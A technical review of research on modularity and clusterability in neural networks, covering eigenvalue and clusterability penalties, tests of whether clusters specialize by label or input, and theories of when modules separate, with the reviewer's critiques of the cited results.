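The experiment that came closest to testing specialization by input or label used a mixture of MNIST and images of white vertical lines, which were labelled by the number of lines. In one version, both datasets supplied examples of all ten labels. In another, the line images had labels 0 to 4 and the digits had labels 5 to 9. If separate regions of the network handled separate kinds of input, a network trained on the mixture should be more clusterable than one trained on either dataset alone. Instead,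 its clusterability was between the two. Without dropout, the normalized cut was 7.36 for lines alone, 8.88 for digits alone, 7.96 for the mixture with shared labels and 8.26 for the mixture with separate labels. This result contradicts Filan and colleagues' original guess about clusters, though they warn against generalizing from such an artificial dataset.

### The penalty on the graph's eigenvalues

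Gradient descent cannot easily lower the normalized cut directly, because the score depends on a division of the neurons that can change abruptly when the weights change. Filan and colleagues penalized a smoother quantity that is closely related to it. Let A be the table of edge strengths in the weight graph, and let D be a diagonal matrix that lists the total edge strength of each neuron. The normalized graph Laplacian is

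$$L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}(D - A)$$

This matrix has a list of characteristic numbers called eigenvalues, the smallest of which is always 0. If the graph consists of two disconnected pieces, the second eigenvalue is also 0. With three pieces, the third is 0 too, and so on. Small eigenvalues beyond the first therefore mean that the graph is nearly disconnected. The second eigenvalue can't exceed the normalized cut of any division into two. In the four-by-four example, it is about 0.39, just below the normalized cut of 0.4. Eigenvalues also have a simple derivative with respect to the weights, so they can be used as a term in the loss.

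Training could make a network look more clusterable without changing what it computes. If a neuron passes on only positive values, doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the weight graph but not the network's outputs. Filan and colleagues prevented this by rescaling every hidden neuron after each training step so that its incoming weights and bias always had the same overall size.

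Computing eigenvalues was slow, mostly because of a coding problem they discovered just before publication, so they tested the penalty on small networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, using MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. They trained ten networks with the second, third and fourth eigenvalues added to the loss at a weight of 0.1, and ten without the penalty. The table gives the averages before and after pruning.

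| Penalty | Pruned | Normalized cut | Shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

The figures only partly support Filan and colleagues' description of the penalized networks as more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms, with little loss of accuracy. Before pruning, the penalized networks scored worse than their own shuffled copies, so the fall from 10.02 to 8.93 must come from a change in the sizes of the weights. If anything, the arrangement of the weights made the score worse. After pruning, the arrangement did contribute, but the error rate was 10.4 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for pruned networks without the penalty, which is not a small loss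 on such an easy task.

The clusters were also far from fully separated. A normalized cut of 5.51 means that, on average, 46 percent of a cluster's connection weight went to other clusters, whereas later penalties with preassigned clusters pushed the clusterability score C close to 1. This is probably because penalizing the second to fourth eigenvalues favors splitting the network into two, three or four pieces, while the evaluation used 12 clusters.

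Filan and colleagues measured only the wiring and the accuracy of the whole network. They did not test what the resulting clusters computed, either by switching clusters off or by comparing labels.

They also tried a method that takes less computation and changes only the starting weights. They gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, and then trained as usual. In the full-size networks on MNIST, this lowered the normalized cut after pruning from 8.88 to 5.75, and test accuracy stayed at about 98 percent. Because the tags were random, the groups had no connection to the task when training began. The final clusters were probably the tagged groups. If so, the networks learned the task within an arbitrary division without losing accuracy. Neither method made convolutional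 networks much more clusterable.

### Importance and coherence

Hod, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (also circulated as *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*), developed tests for what clusters do. They clustered networks that they or others had already trained in standard ways. Their results therefore bear on whether clusters in the weights mean anything, but cannot show whether a penalty makes clusters specialize.

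Hod and colleagues started from an ideal case in which the overall task needs every subtask, only one cluster performs each subtask, and no cluster performs more than one. Switching off a cluster in such a network should do serious damage, and they called a cluster important if it did. They also expected the neurons in a cluster to respond to the same features, which they called coherence.

They scored importance and coherence using the two switch-off measures from the earlier three-network example. The overall drop in accuracy was their score for importance, and the gap between classes was one of three scores for coherence. The second coherence score was how strongly a single image could activate all the cluster's neurons after a program had adjusted its pixels to maximize that activation. A high score suggests that the neurons respond to similar features. For the third, they fed that image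 to the whole network and measured the entropy of its output. Entropy is low when the network confidently picks one class, which would link the cluster to that label.

They grouped neurons by the weights between them or by how closely their activity rose and fell together across images. They did this for the whole network at once and layer by layer, and analysed each layer's part of a cluster separately. They compared every cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, and summarized each comparison as

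$$\frac{2x}{x+\mu}$$

where x is the cluster's score and μ is the average score of the random groups. The result is 1 if the two are equal. A value of 1.17 means that the cluster's score is about 40 percent higher, and a value of 0.68 means that it is about half as high. The table shows the averages for layer-by-layer clustering. For the first three measures, values above 1 indicate more importance or coherence than in random groups. For output entropy, values below 1 do.

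| Network and data | Clustered by | Accuracy drop | Gap between classes | Image score | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Weights | 1.06 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| | Activity | 0.93 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Weights | 0.81 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| | Activity | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 0.81 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
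| | Activity | 0.96 | 0.70 | 1.38 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 1.17 | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| | Activity | 1.08 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Weights | – | – | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| | Activity | – | – | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | Weights | 0.97 | 0.97 | – | – |
| | Activity | 0.98 | 0.97 | – | – |

(VGG and ResNet are standard convolutional designs. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.)

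Averages can hide a few exceptional clusters, so Hod and colleagues also tested whether more clusters than expected ranked near the top among their random groups. More did so for importance in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and clustering method, including several where the average was below 1. In those networks, a minority of clusters were unusually important, but the typical cluster was no more important than random neurons.

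The clusters showed almost no sign of specializing on labels. The gap between classes was significantly larger than expected in only 2 of 20 combinations, both in the CIFAR-10 network clustered by weights, and even there the average gap was well below that of random groups. A small gap can mean that switching off the cluster did little damage, but that can't explain VGG-16. Switching off a cluster there did more damage than switching off random neurons and spread it more evenly across classes, so these clusters were, if anything, less tied to labels than random neurons.

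The evidence for shared input features was better. The image score was significantly high in 15 of 20 combinations, but in none of those for the small convolutional network. Most of the effects were small, with averages of 1.02 to 1.10. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) describes image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized", but these small effects qualify the claim of local specialization.

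### Duplicates and the two-digit task

A group of near-copies of one neuron would also get a high image score, since any image that activates one of them activates them all. Hod and colleagues give two reasons to think that such redundancy does not fully explain the high scores. The first is that clustering by activity should pick up duplicates more readily than clustering by weights, but it did not reliably give higher scores. It did give higher scores in the CIFAR-10 network, where the average image score was 1.38 for activity-based clusters and 1.01 for weight-based ones. That network was trained with dropout, which encourages duplication.

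Second, they retrained the CIFAR-10 network without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should leave fewer duplicates, and reported that many scores rose. But the paper gives the retrained networks identical figures, to the third decimal, on the switch-off test and the image test, so at least one set must be a mistake. If the figures belong to the image test, the score for activity-based clusters fell from 1.38 to 1.05 after retraining. Redundancy would then account for most of the effect in the network where the effect was strongest.

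The clusters that were easiest to interpret came from a task with two known parts. Hod and colleagues trained fully connected networks on the "diff" version of the halves task, in which the answer is the last digit of the sum of two handwritten digits. They clustered the first layer and, for each cluster, made an image of the pixels that its neurons' activity tracked. Almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the input image, and random groups of the same size were less one-sided.

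This is good evidence that the clusters grouped neurons with similar roles, and the result held whether Hod and colleagues clustered by weights or by activity. But first-layer neurons receive the pixels directly, and for the weight-based clusters the pixels were also nodes in the graph, so the algorithm could group neurons by which side of the image they were connected to. Hod and colleagues also did not switch off the left-hand clusters to see whether the network then failed only on the left digit.

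There is less need for later layers to keep the halves apart. Hod and colleagues point out that a network can compute the sum with 100 neurons, one for each pair of digits. Each neuron switches on only when the left and right digits of its pair are both present, and then signals their sum. Every neuron would then depend on both inputs, even though the task presents them separately.

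## Experiments and theory on networks divided by design, 2021 to 2025

A penalty may fail to make clusters specialize because it leaves too many connections between them. Researchers can test this explanation by building the division into the network and setting the number of connections across it. Béna and Goodman (2025) did this in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* and found that two clusters became strongly specialized only when there were almost no connections between them.

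### Two clusters that share one bit

Their networks are recurrent and consist of two equally sized clusters, which they call modules. Connections are dense within each cluster, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between clusters exists in each direction. In the main experiment each cluster has 25 neurons, so there are 625 possible connections each way, and p can range from 1/625 (a single connection) to 1 (all of them). The network runs for two to five time steps, during which the clusters exchange signals.

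Each cluster receives an image of one handwritten digit from MNIST and never receives the other cluster's image. The correct answer is one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether they have the same parity (both odd or both even). With a 0 and a 3, the parities differ and the answer is 3. The paper's formula gives 0 instead, but this makes no difference because Béna and Goodman trained the networks on both the rule and its mirror image. Each cluster has its own output layer, and the cluster with the largest single output value determines the network's answer.

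This task should favour specialization, because each cluster can recognize its own digit independently and only needs the other cluster to pass on whether the other digit is odd or even.

Béna and Goodman measure how divided the wiring is with Q, the score that Clune and colleagues used for evolved networks. Each cluster of n neurons has n² internal connections, and pn² connections run in each direction between the clusters, so the share of connections inside clusters is 1/(1 + p). With random wiring between two equal clusters, that share would be 1/2. Q is the difference:

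$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

Q is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches 0.5 as p approaches 0. If all the connections had the same strength, the clusterability score C would be 1/(1 + p), which equals Q + 0.5, so a Q of 0.4 would correspond to a C of 0.9.

### Three measures of specialization

After training a network, Béna and Goodman freeze its weights and measure specialization in three ways. One is probing, in which they train a new network, the probe, to identify each digit from one cluster's activity alone. If the cluster has specialized on the left digit, the probe should succeed on that digit and fail on the right one.

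For ablation, they train one new readout to classify both digits from the two clusters together. They then silence one cluster and check which digit the readout can no longer classify.

The correlation measure compares a cluster's activity on pairs of examples that share one digit but not the other. If the activity stays similar when only the right digit changes, the cluster tracks the left digit.

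They rescale each score so that 0 is the baseline, such as chance accuracy, and 1 is perfect. For each cluster, they subtract the score for the right digit from the score for the left digit. If the results are $F_A$ and $F_B$, the specialization of the whole network is

$$F = \frac{|F_A - F_B|}{2}$$

For example, suppose that a probe of cluster A identifies the left digit correctly 95 percent of the time and the right digit 55 percent of the time. Chance is 10 percent, so the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.5, and $F_A$ is 0.44. If cluster B has the same scores with the digits swapped, $F_B$ is −0.44 and F is 0.44. Two clusters that carried the same information about both digits would give an F of 0.

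Even a perfect division of labour would score slightly below 1 on the probing measure. If the only information cluster A receives about the right digit is its parity, a probe can use that to narrow ten digits down to five and guess correctly 20 percent of the time, which would make F about 0.89.

All three measures show what information a cluster holds, which may be more than the network uses. The ablation measure resembles a switch-off test, but it counts the errors of a readout trained afterwards rather than the network's own errors. A cluster would therefore seem less specialized than it is if it held traces of the other digit that never affect the network's answer.

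### How few connections specialization requires

Specialization was weak even when Q was above 0.4, which network researchers would consider very modular. All three measures of specialization rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. At a Q of 0.4, about 69 of the 625 possible connections from each cluster to the other exist, which is evidently more than enough to mix their information.

An earlier preprint of the paper, first posted in 2021, likewise concluded that a modular structure does not guarantee specialization "except at extreme levels". At a Q of 0.49, only about 1 in 100 of the possible connections between the clusters exist.

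If all connections are equally strong, a Q of 0.4 corresponds to a C of 0.9, and a Q of 0.49 to a C of 0.99. The penalty of Golechha and colleagues brought a language model to a C of 0.97. The comparison is rough, since their model had four clusters and did a very different task, and it probably makes the penalty look more effective than it is. C depends on squared weights, so weak connections hardly affect it. If all 625 connections in each direction existed but were only a tenth as strong as those inside clusters, C would still be 0.99. Later neurons could amplify these weak signals, and one bit is little information to transmit.

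The networks with the clearest division of labour were bad at the task. Accuracy rose with the number of connections, and with very few connections it was only about 60 percent. A network that recognized both digits perfectly but chose between them at random would be right 55 percent of the time, because the two digits are the same in a tenth of the examples. So the most separate clusters barely exchanged the one bit that the task requires.

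### Inputs, capacity and correlation

In this experiment, the separate inputs already gave each cluster its own task. Cluster A can get information about the right digit only through the connections from cluster B, so removing connections preserves the separation that the inputs created. Clusters in a penalized layer usually don't start with this separation, since earlier layers can pass them information about any part of the input.

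Béna and Goodman also tested networks in which both clusters receive both images, which is closer to that situation. Specialization was much lower and depended mainly on the number of neurons in each cluster. It appeared when a cluster was too small to recognize both digits by itself. This makes sense because a cluster with enough neurons can learn both digits without doing worse on either. A clusterability penalty weakens the connections between clusters but does not reduce the number of neurons in each cluster, so it does not create this pressure to specialize.

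Clusters also specialized more when they shared one output layer than when each had its own. With separate outputs, one cluster often made most of the decisions, so it had to recognize both digits. By the measures used, this is a lack of specialization, though Béna and Goodman note that making decisions and supplying context could count as separate jobs. Passing the clusters' signals through a narrow layer of five neurons before the output also increased specialization.

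They then made the two images show the same digit more often than chance. When the digits were highly correlated, the clusters did not specialize, since knowing either digit made the other much easier to predict. Part of this effect may come from how they measured specialization. Suppose the probes are trained and tested on pairs whose digits match 55 percent of the time. A probe that can read only the left digit from cluster A can still guess that the right-hand digit is the same, which gives it a rescaled score of 0.5. F would then be 0.5 even if the clusters were completely disconnected. Specialization was stronger when the two clusters instead received letters from separate parts of the alphabet.

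Béna and Goodman published the effects of cluster size, connections and correlation as colour maps, each averaged over the factor it leaves out. The maps show the direction of each effect but not the exact point at which specialization appears.

### Changes over time

Specialization also changed while a network was running. When the images stayed the same throughout, specialization dropped as soon as the clusters began to exchange signals over many connections, then stayed level. When the images contained noise that changed at every step, further exchanges brought new information, and specialization kept falling.

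In another test, the inputs began as pure noise and the digits appeared at random times. When only the left digit had appeared, both clusters specialized on it, including the one that would later receive the right digit. Once both had appeared, each cluster first specialized on its own digit and then gradually lost its specialization. Béna and Goodman compared networks with 1, 10 and 100 connections between the clusters and found that these shifts were faster in networks with more connections.

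Most networks trained with clusterability penalties have no time steps. But running a recurrent network for several steps is equivalent to passing a signal through several layers with the same weights. Clusters in an ordinary network could similarly be specialized in one layer and mixed in the next if nothing restricts the connections between those layers.

### What the division has to match

*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) derives mathematically what a network's division must have in common with the data for its parts to learn separate things.

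One of their simplest datasets has eight objects, each large or small, square or round, and red or blue. The input gives these three features as values of +1 or −1, along with a tag unique to the object, such as its position. Some outputs depend only on the features. The others are unique responses that the network has to memorize for each object. The network can compute the feature outputs from the features or memorize which answer goes with each tag. Both methods work on the training objects, but a new object has an unfamiliar tag, so only the first method generalizes fully.

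The features are also much quicker to learn. They vary in only three independent ways, so four objects chosen at random are enough to learn the feature outputs 91 percent of the time, whereas learning the responses to the tags requires all eight.

Jarvis and colleagues analysed linear networks, whose neurons simply add up their weighted inputs, because the course of gradient descent can then be calculated exactly. An undivided network always ends up using both methods. Each feature coincides with a fixed pattern of tags in the training data, and gradient descent strengthens the two together, in proportion to how strongly they appear in the input. Their formulas imply that, at the end of training, the tags supply the following share of the signal to each feature output:

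$$\frac{k\,r^2}{2^n + k\,r^2}$$

Here n is the number of features, k is the number of copies of the tag in the input, and r is the tag's strength. With three features and three copies of strength 1, the share is 3/11, or 27 percent.

Giving the two kinds of output separate hidden layers does not lower this share, because the neurons that compute the feature outputs still receive the tags. It falls to zero only if one cluster receives just the features and produces just the feature outputs, while the other handles the tags and the memorized responses.

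Jarvis and colleagues mean exact separation when they call specialization impossible in an undivided network. With ten features and one copy of the tag, the tags' share would be 1/1025, or about 0.1 percent, which is too small for any practical test to detect. The mixing therefore matters more when the tags are more prominent.

They also tested convolutional networks on three MNIST digits placed side by side. Some outputs identified each digit separately, and the rest classified the whole number, from 0 to 999, as one of a thousand unrelated categories. In an undivided network, learning the categories interfered with learning the digits and made the digit outputs less accurate on new images. In a network with two parallel sets of filters, one for each kind of output, the digit outputs had almost no error on either training or test images. Both sets of filters received the whole image, so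 in this case dividing the network by output was enough to prevent the interference.

Jarvis and colleagues decided in advance which part of the network would serve which outputs. They left open how a network could find the right division during training, and a clusterability penalty doesn't solve this problem either.

### The energy cost of mixing

Another theory describes when it is more efficient for individual neurons to represent only one variable each. Neuroscientists have long known that some neurons do this, while others respond to a combination of variables, which is called mixed selectivity.

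Whittington and colleagues, in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), explained the difference by the facts that brain activity uses energy and that neurons cannot fire at negative rates. They proved that in a simple linear model with statistically independent variables, the representation that uses the least energy gives each neuron only one variable. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024), showed that independence is a stronger condition than necessary. The result depends mostly on whether the variables can take their extreme values at the same time.

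In the model, a list of variables s determines the neurons' activities z, from which the network must be able to recover s exactly:

$$z = W_{\text{in}}\,s + b_{\text{in}}, \qquad s = W_{\text{out}}\,z + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad z \ge 0$$

Among the networks that satisfy these conditions, the theory looks for the one with the lowest cost:

$$\langle \lVert z \rVert^2 \rangle + \lambda\left(\lVert W_{\text{in}} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{out}} \rVert^2\right)$$

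The first term is the sum of every neuron's average squared activity, and the second is a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights.

Mixing can increase the penalty on activity because activity is not allowed to be negative. If a variable can be negative, the neuron that represents it needs a bias large enough to keep its activity at or above zero. A larger bias means more activity and so a larger penalty.

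### A worked example with two variables

Suppose two variables, $s_1$ and $s_2$, can each be −1, 0 or 1, and all nine pairs are equally common. One way to represent them is with separate neurons:

$$z_1 = s_1 + 1, \qquad z_2 = s_2 + 1$$

Another is with mixed neurons that carry the sum and the difference:

$$z_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}} + b, \qquad z_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}} + b$$

The network can recover both variables from either pair of neurons. Dividing by √2 gives both designs the same sum of squared weights, so only the activity penalty differs.

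Because the variables average zero and are uncorrelated, the activity penalty is the average of $s_1^2 + s_2^2$, which is the same for both designs, plus the squares of the two biases. Separate neurons need biases of 1, whose squares add up to 2. For the mixed neurons, the sum and the difference can each fall to −2, so each bias b must be 2/√2, and the squares add up to 4, which makes the penalty larger than for separate neurons.

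If we now remove the four corner pairs, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each variable can still be −1 by itself, so the separate neurons need the same biases as before. But the sum and the difference now never fall below −1, so b can shrink to 1/√2. The squares for the mixed neurons then add up to only 1, which is less than the total for the separate neurons.

| Pairs that occur | Cost with separate neurons | Cost with mixed neurons | Cheaper |
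|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 3.33 | 5.33 | Separate |
| All except (0, 0) | 3.50 | 5.50 | Separate |
| All except the four corners | 2.80 | 1.80 | Mixed |

The middle row shows that independence is not necessary. Without the pair (0, 0), the variables are no longer independent, because if one is 0, the other can't be. But all the corners remain, so separate neurons are still more efficient.

Cutting a small piece off each corner doesn't change the result either. Suppose the variables can take any values between −1 and 1 for which $|s_1| + |s_2|$ is at most t, and positive and negative values are equally common in every combination. The squared biases then add up to t² for the mixed neurons and 2 for the separate neurons, so mixing gives the smaller sum only when t is below √2, or about 1.41. At that threshold, each missing corner takes up about 29 percent of each side it touches.

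Dorrell and colleagues give an exact condition for any number of variables, including correlated ones. Let $\bar{s}_j$ be variable j minus its average, with the sign chosen so that it extends at least as far above zero as below. The best representation uses only separate neurons if every possible way of mixing the variables, described by a list of weights w, satisfies

$$\left(\min\, w^\top \bar{s}\right)^2 + \sum_{j \neq j'} w_j w_{j'} \langle \bar{s}_j \bar{s}_{j'} \rangle > \sum_j \left(w_j \min \bar{s}_j\right)^2$$

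The first term is the squared bias of the mixed neuron, and the right-hand side is the total squared bias of the separate neurons that would replace it. The middle term adjusts for correlation, which can make the mixed neuron's activity vary more or less. Mixing weights that involve only one variable give equality, since they don't mix anything. If any mixture violates the condition, the best representation contains some mixed neurons. The condition does not include λ, so it does not depend on how heavily weights are penalized relative to activity.

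### Tests of the energy theory

In linear networks, Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which deleting one data point changed the best representation from separate to mixed. Across many datasets, how far the condition was violated predicted how mixed the neurons became, while a measure of statistical dependence did not.

The theory covers only linear networks, but its main prediction also held in nonlinear ones. In one experiment, a network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied there. The researchers penalized activity and large weights and required neuron activity to be nonnegative. When region and position were independent, the hidden neurons separated them with these constraints but not without them. As the researchers removed more of the extreme combinations of region and position, the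 neurons mixed the two variables more. Correlating the variables while keeping all the extreme combinations caused less mixing, even when the statistical dependence was equal.

This only appears to conflict with Béna and Goodman's finding that correlated inputs prevent specialization, because the two studies measured different things. Dorrell and colleagues measured the information a neuron's activity provides about one variable when the others are already known, so a correlation between the variables doesn't count as mixing in the neuron.

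### Where a clusterability penalty differs

The energy theory does not show that a clusterability penalty should produce specialization. In the theory, separate neurons are better only because they need less activity, and C does not depend on activity. C does not favour small weights either, since multiplying every weight in a layer by ten leaves it unchanged. Many networks do have neurons whose activity cannot be negative, and many researchers penalize large weights, but neither is part of the clusterability penalty. Independent variables also do not always separate by themselves. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks that developed mixed selectivity on a task with two independent memory channels.

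The penalty also acts on clusters, whereas the theory is about single neurons. Two mixed neurons in the same cluster don't lower C, but if they are in different clusters, the effect on C depends on which layers the penalty covers. In the two-variable example, suppose $s_1$ and $z_1$ are in cluster A, and $s_2$ and $z_2$ are in cluster B. With separate neurons, C is 1 for both $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ because no weight crosses between the clusters. With mixed neurons, C is 0.5 because half of the squared weight in each matrix crosses. A penalty on both matrices therefore favours separate neurons whether or not the corner pairs occur, even when mixing would save energy.

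If the penalty covers only a later matrix, C can be 1 for both designs, as in the earlier example with u + v and u − v. Covering every layer works here because each variable has its own input neuron, which can be assigned to a cluster in advance. In a photograph, the same pixels carry information about the object, its colour and the lighting, so no division of the pixels between clusters would separate them.

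## The 2024 and early 2025 reports that clusters specialize by label

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) used a penalty to divide one layer of an image classifier into four clusters, and reported that the clusters then specialized on labels. Unlike Jarvis and colleagues, they did not decide in advance which outputs each cluster would serve. They also did not give each cluster its own image, the condition under which Béna and Goodman found that their clusters specialized best. They presented the paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

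In February 2025, two of the three researchers and new co-authors extended the work to small transformers (the design behind most language models) and some larger language models in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025). They later revised this paper and retitled it *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, which is the source of the clusterability score C. According to the abstracts of both the workshop paper and the February paper, the method produces "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits", where a circuit is the set of connections a network uses for one task.

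### The enmeshment loss and the clusterability loss

The workshop paper calls its penalty an enmeshment loss, and the 2025 paper calls its own a clusterability loss. Both reward the share of a layer's weight that lies inside clusters, so the "enmeshment" score, confusingly, rises as the clusters become less enmeshed. The only difference between the formulas is that the 2025 paper adds up the squares of the weights instead of the weights themselves, because Golechha and colleagues wanted to penalize large weights more heavily.

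The first formula, as printed, is flawed because positive and negative weights cancel. Crossing weights of 5 and −5 would add nothing to the total, so two closely connected clusters could count as separate. For the earlier four-by-four matrix, the printed formula gives 12/14, or about 0.86, compared with 0.8 using absolute values and 0.9 using squares. The researchers probably used absolute values in practice, since their clustering algorithm takes the square root of each neuron's total weight, which is impossible if the total is negative.

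The change also affects what a high score means. With four equal clusters, a score of 0.99 on absolute weights means that the average weight between clusters is about 1/300 the size of the average weight inside a cluster. With squared weights, a typical weight between clusters can be about 1/17 the size of one inside a cluster for the same score.

### How the researchers formed the clusters

In the workshop paper, Golechha and colleagues first checked whether ordinary training produces usable clusters. They adapted the spectral clustering of Filan and colleagues to group a single layer's input and output neurons. Even with only two clusters, the score was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a layer with no structure. They judged the clusters far too mixed to study separately.

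They then trained networks normally for one pass through the data, so that important connections could form. Next, the algorithm divided a layer into clusters based on its weights, and training continued for ten more passes with the penalty. The score reached 0.99, and the researchers reported that the network performed about as well as the original.

This procedure makes it hard to isolate the effect of the penalty. After one pass through the data, strongly connected neurons may already specialize in the same labels. The algorithm would then put them in the same cluster, and the penalty would only preserve their specialization.

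Golechha and colleagues avoided this problem in the 2025 paper by assigning the clusters before training and applying the penalty from the first step. In a layer that connects 64 neurons to 64 others, the first 16 inputs and the first 16 outputs form one cluster, the next 16 of each form the second, and so on. The weights are still random when the clusters are assigned, so no cluster has a special connection to any label.

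The text of the 2025 paper gives the penalty's weight λ as 40, but a table in its later version lists 20. The workshop paper has the same table entry, so the 20 is probably left over from the earlier experiments. With either value, separating the clusters can lower the loss far more than classifying correctly can. Raising C from 0.25 to 1 lowers the loss by 30 if λ is 40, and by 15 if it is 20. A classifier that gives all ten labels equal probability has an ordinary loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and becoming perfect can't lower the loss by more than that. The network can still separate the clusters and classify correctly, because many different sets of weights have a C near 1.

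It is less clear which procedure produced the published CIFAR-10 results. Both papers report that circuits in an ordinary network contain 61.25 percent more parameters on average than circuits in a penalized one. Networks trained in different ways would be unlikely to give figures that match to the second decimal, so the longer paper probably reuses at least some results from the workshop paper.

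### The layers that stayed free to mix

The CIFAR-10 network starts with one convolutional layer of 16 filters, which turns each photograph into 4,096 numbers. A fully connected layer, fc1, reduces these to 64. The penalized layer, fc2, connects fc1's 64 neurons to another 64, and the output layer produces ten scores, one for each label.

The penalty applies only to fc2. The layers around it can still mix signals freely, and fc1 alone has 262,144 weights, about 97 percent of the network's parameters. Nothing in the design makes it easier for one cluster than another to learn a particular label, such as "truck".

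The network may also have had another free layer. The layers that the researchers list have 267,328 parameters in total, counting one bias per filter, but the 2025 paper reports 271,424. The difference of 4,096 is exactly the size of a second 64-by-64 matrix. If such a matrix came after fc2, the network could combine signals from different clusters again before the output layer.

For MNIST, the researchers used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each.

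### Results by label

Golechha and colleagues ran the keep-only and switch-off tests on each of the four clusters and plotted the accuracy for each label. On CIFAR-10, cluster 1 was sufficient and necessary for "truck", as cluster 3 was for "deer". Cluster 0 contributed mainly to "ship" and somewhat to "airplane" and "bird".

The same tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, gave similar results. In the workshop paper, Golechha and colleagues described both sets of plots as showing "individual clusters learning near-complete circuits for various labels", though they did not discuss particular digits. They concluded that their penalty was "effective at splitting a neural network layer into simpler, more interpretable clusters". They also warned that combining clustering with good performance would probably become more difficult with larger models and harder tasks.

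According to the workshop paper, the CIFAR-10 network was more than 95 percent accurate on every label before any cluster was turned off. A network with one small convolutional layer normally does much worse on photographs outside its training set, so the researchers probably measured accuracy on the training images. If so, the label plots would look the same whether cluster 1 recognizes trucks in general or has memorized many of the trucks in the training set.

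The 2025 paper also applied the penalty to a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113. Earlier research had found that such networks represent each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies and combine these to find the sum. Golechha and colleagues found very similar frequencies in the penalized network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its inputs, and concluded that it had learned the same algorithm. This task is well suited to testing specialization by subtask, because each cluster could handle its own frequency. But the embeddings come before the clusters, so they do not show how the computation is divided among the clusters.

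### The case for specialization

The results for trucks and deer are good evidence that the clusters were not interchangeable. If the researchers assigned the clusters before training, they could not have picked out neurons that already responded to trucks. Cluster 1 passed both tests for trucks, so for that label it neither depended on the other clusters nor duplicated what they computed.

The results also come close to a double dissociation, because losing cluster 1 impaired recognition of trucks and losing cluster 3 impaired recognition of deer.

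The penalty could plausibly cause this kind of specialization. Suppose the network identifies a truck by the combination of wheels and a tall, boxy outline. If no connections cross between clusters, a neuron in fc2 can respond to the combination only if both signals arrive in its own cluster, so training might gather everything used to recognize trucks in one cluster. This pressure is weaker if fc1 detects the combination itself, because it could then pass the result to any cluster, or to several.

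### What accuracy by label leaves out

Even if cluster 0 was specialized, it may have specialized on a kind of input rather than on labels. Ships, airplanes and birds often appear in front of water or sky, so the cluster might respond to blue backgrounds. An experimenter could test this with photographs of ships in front of buildings and frogs on a blue background.

The accuracy for "truck" also counts only how many trucks the network labels correctly. It doesn't count other images that the network mislabels as trucks, so a cluster can look specialized even when it recognizes nothing.

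Suppose that cluster 1 adds 2 points to the score for "truck" on every image, whatever the image shows. On images of anything else, the other clusters together give the correct label 3 points. On images of trucks, they give "automobile" 1 point and "truck" none. The network then behaves as follows:

| Clusters running | Images of trucks | All other images |
|---|---|---|
| All four | "Truck" wins 2 to 1 | Correct label wins 3 to 2 |
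| Only cluster 1 | Network answers "truck" | Network answers "truck" |
| All except cluster 1 | Network answers "automobile" | Correct label wins 3 to 0 |

With only cluster 1 running, accuracy is 100 percent on trucks and 0 on everything else. Without cluster 1, these accuracies are reversed. Cluster 1 therefore passes both tests for "truck", although it can't tell a truck from a frog because all the information about the image comes from the other clusters. Counting how often the network wrongly answers "truck" with only cluster 1 running would detect this.

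Nothing suggests that the CIFAR-10 network worked in this extreme way, but real clusters could partly work like this. For example, a neuron that tracks the overall brightness of a photograph would add a similar amount to the same labels' scores on most images.

### The missing control network

More seriously, the label plots cover only networks trained with the penalty, so they show that the clusters differ from one another but not that the penalty made them differ.

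The clearest examples, which involve trucks, deer and ships, are three of the 40 possible pairings of four clusters with ten labels. Some differences of this kind would appear in any network, as they did in Rossigneux and Haroun's unpenalized classifier.

Golechha and colleagues could easily have made a suitable control. They already had an ordinary network, whose circuits they compared with those of the penalized one. They could have divided its fc2 layer into four groups of the same sizes and plotted accuracy by label for those groups too.

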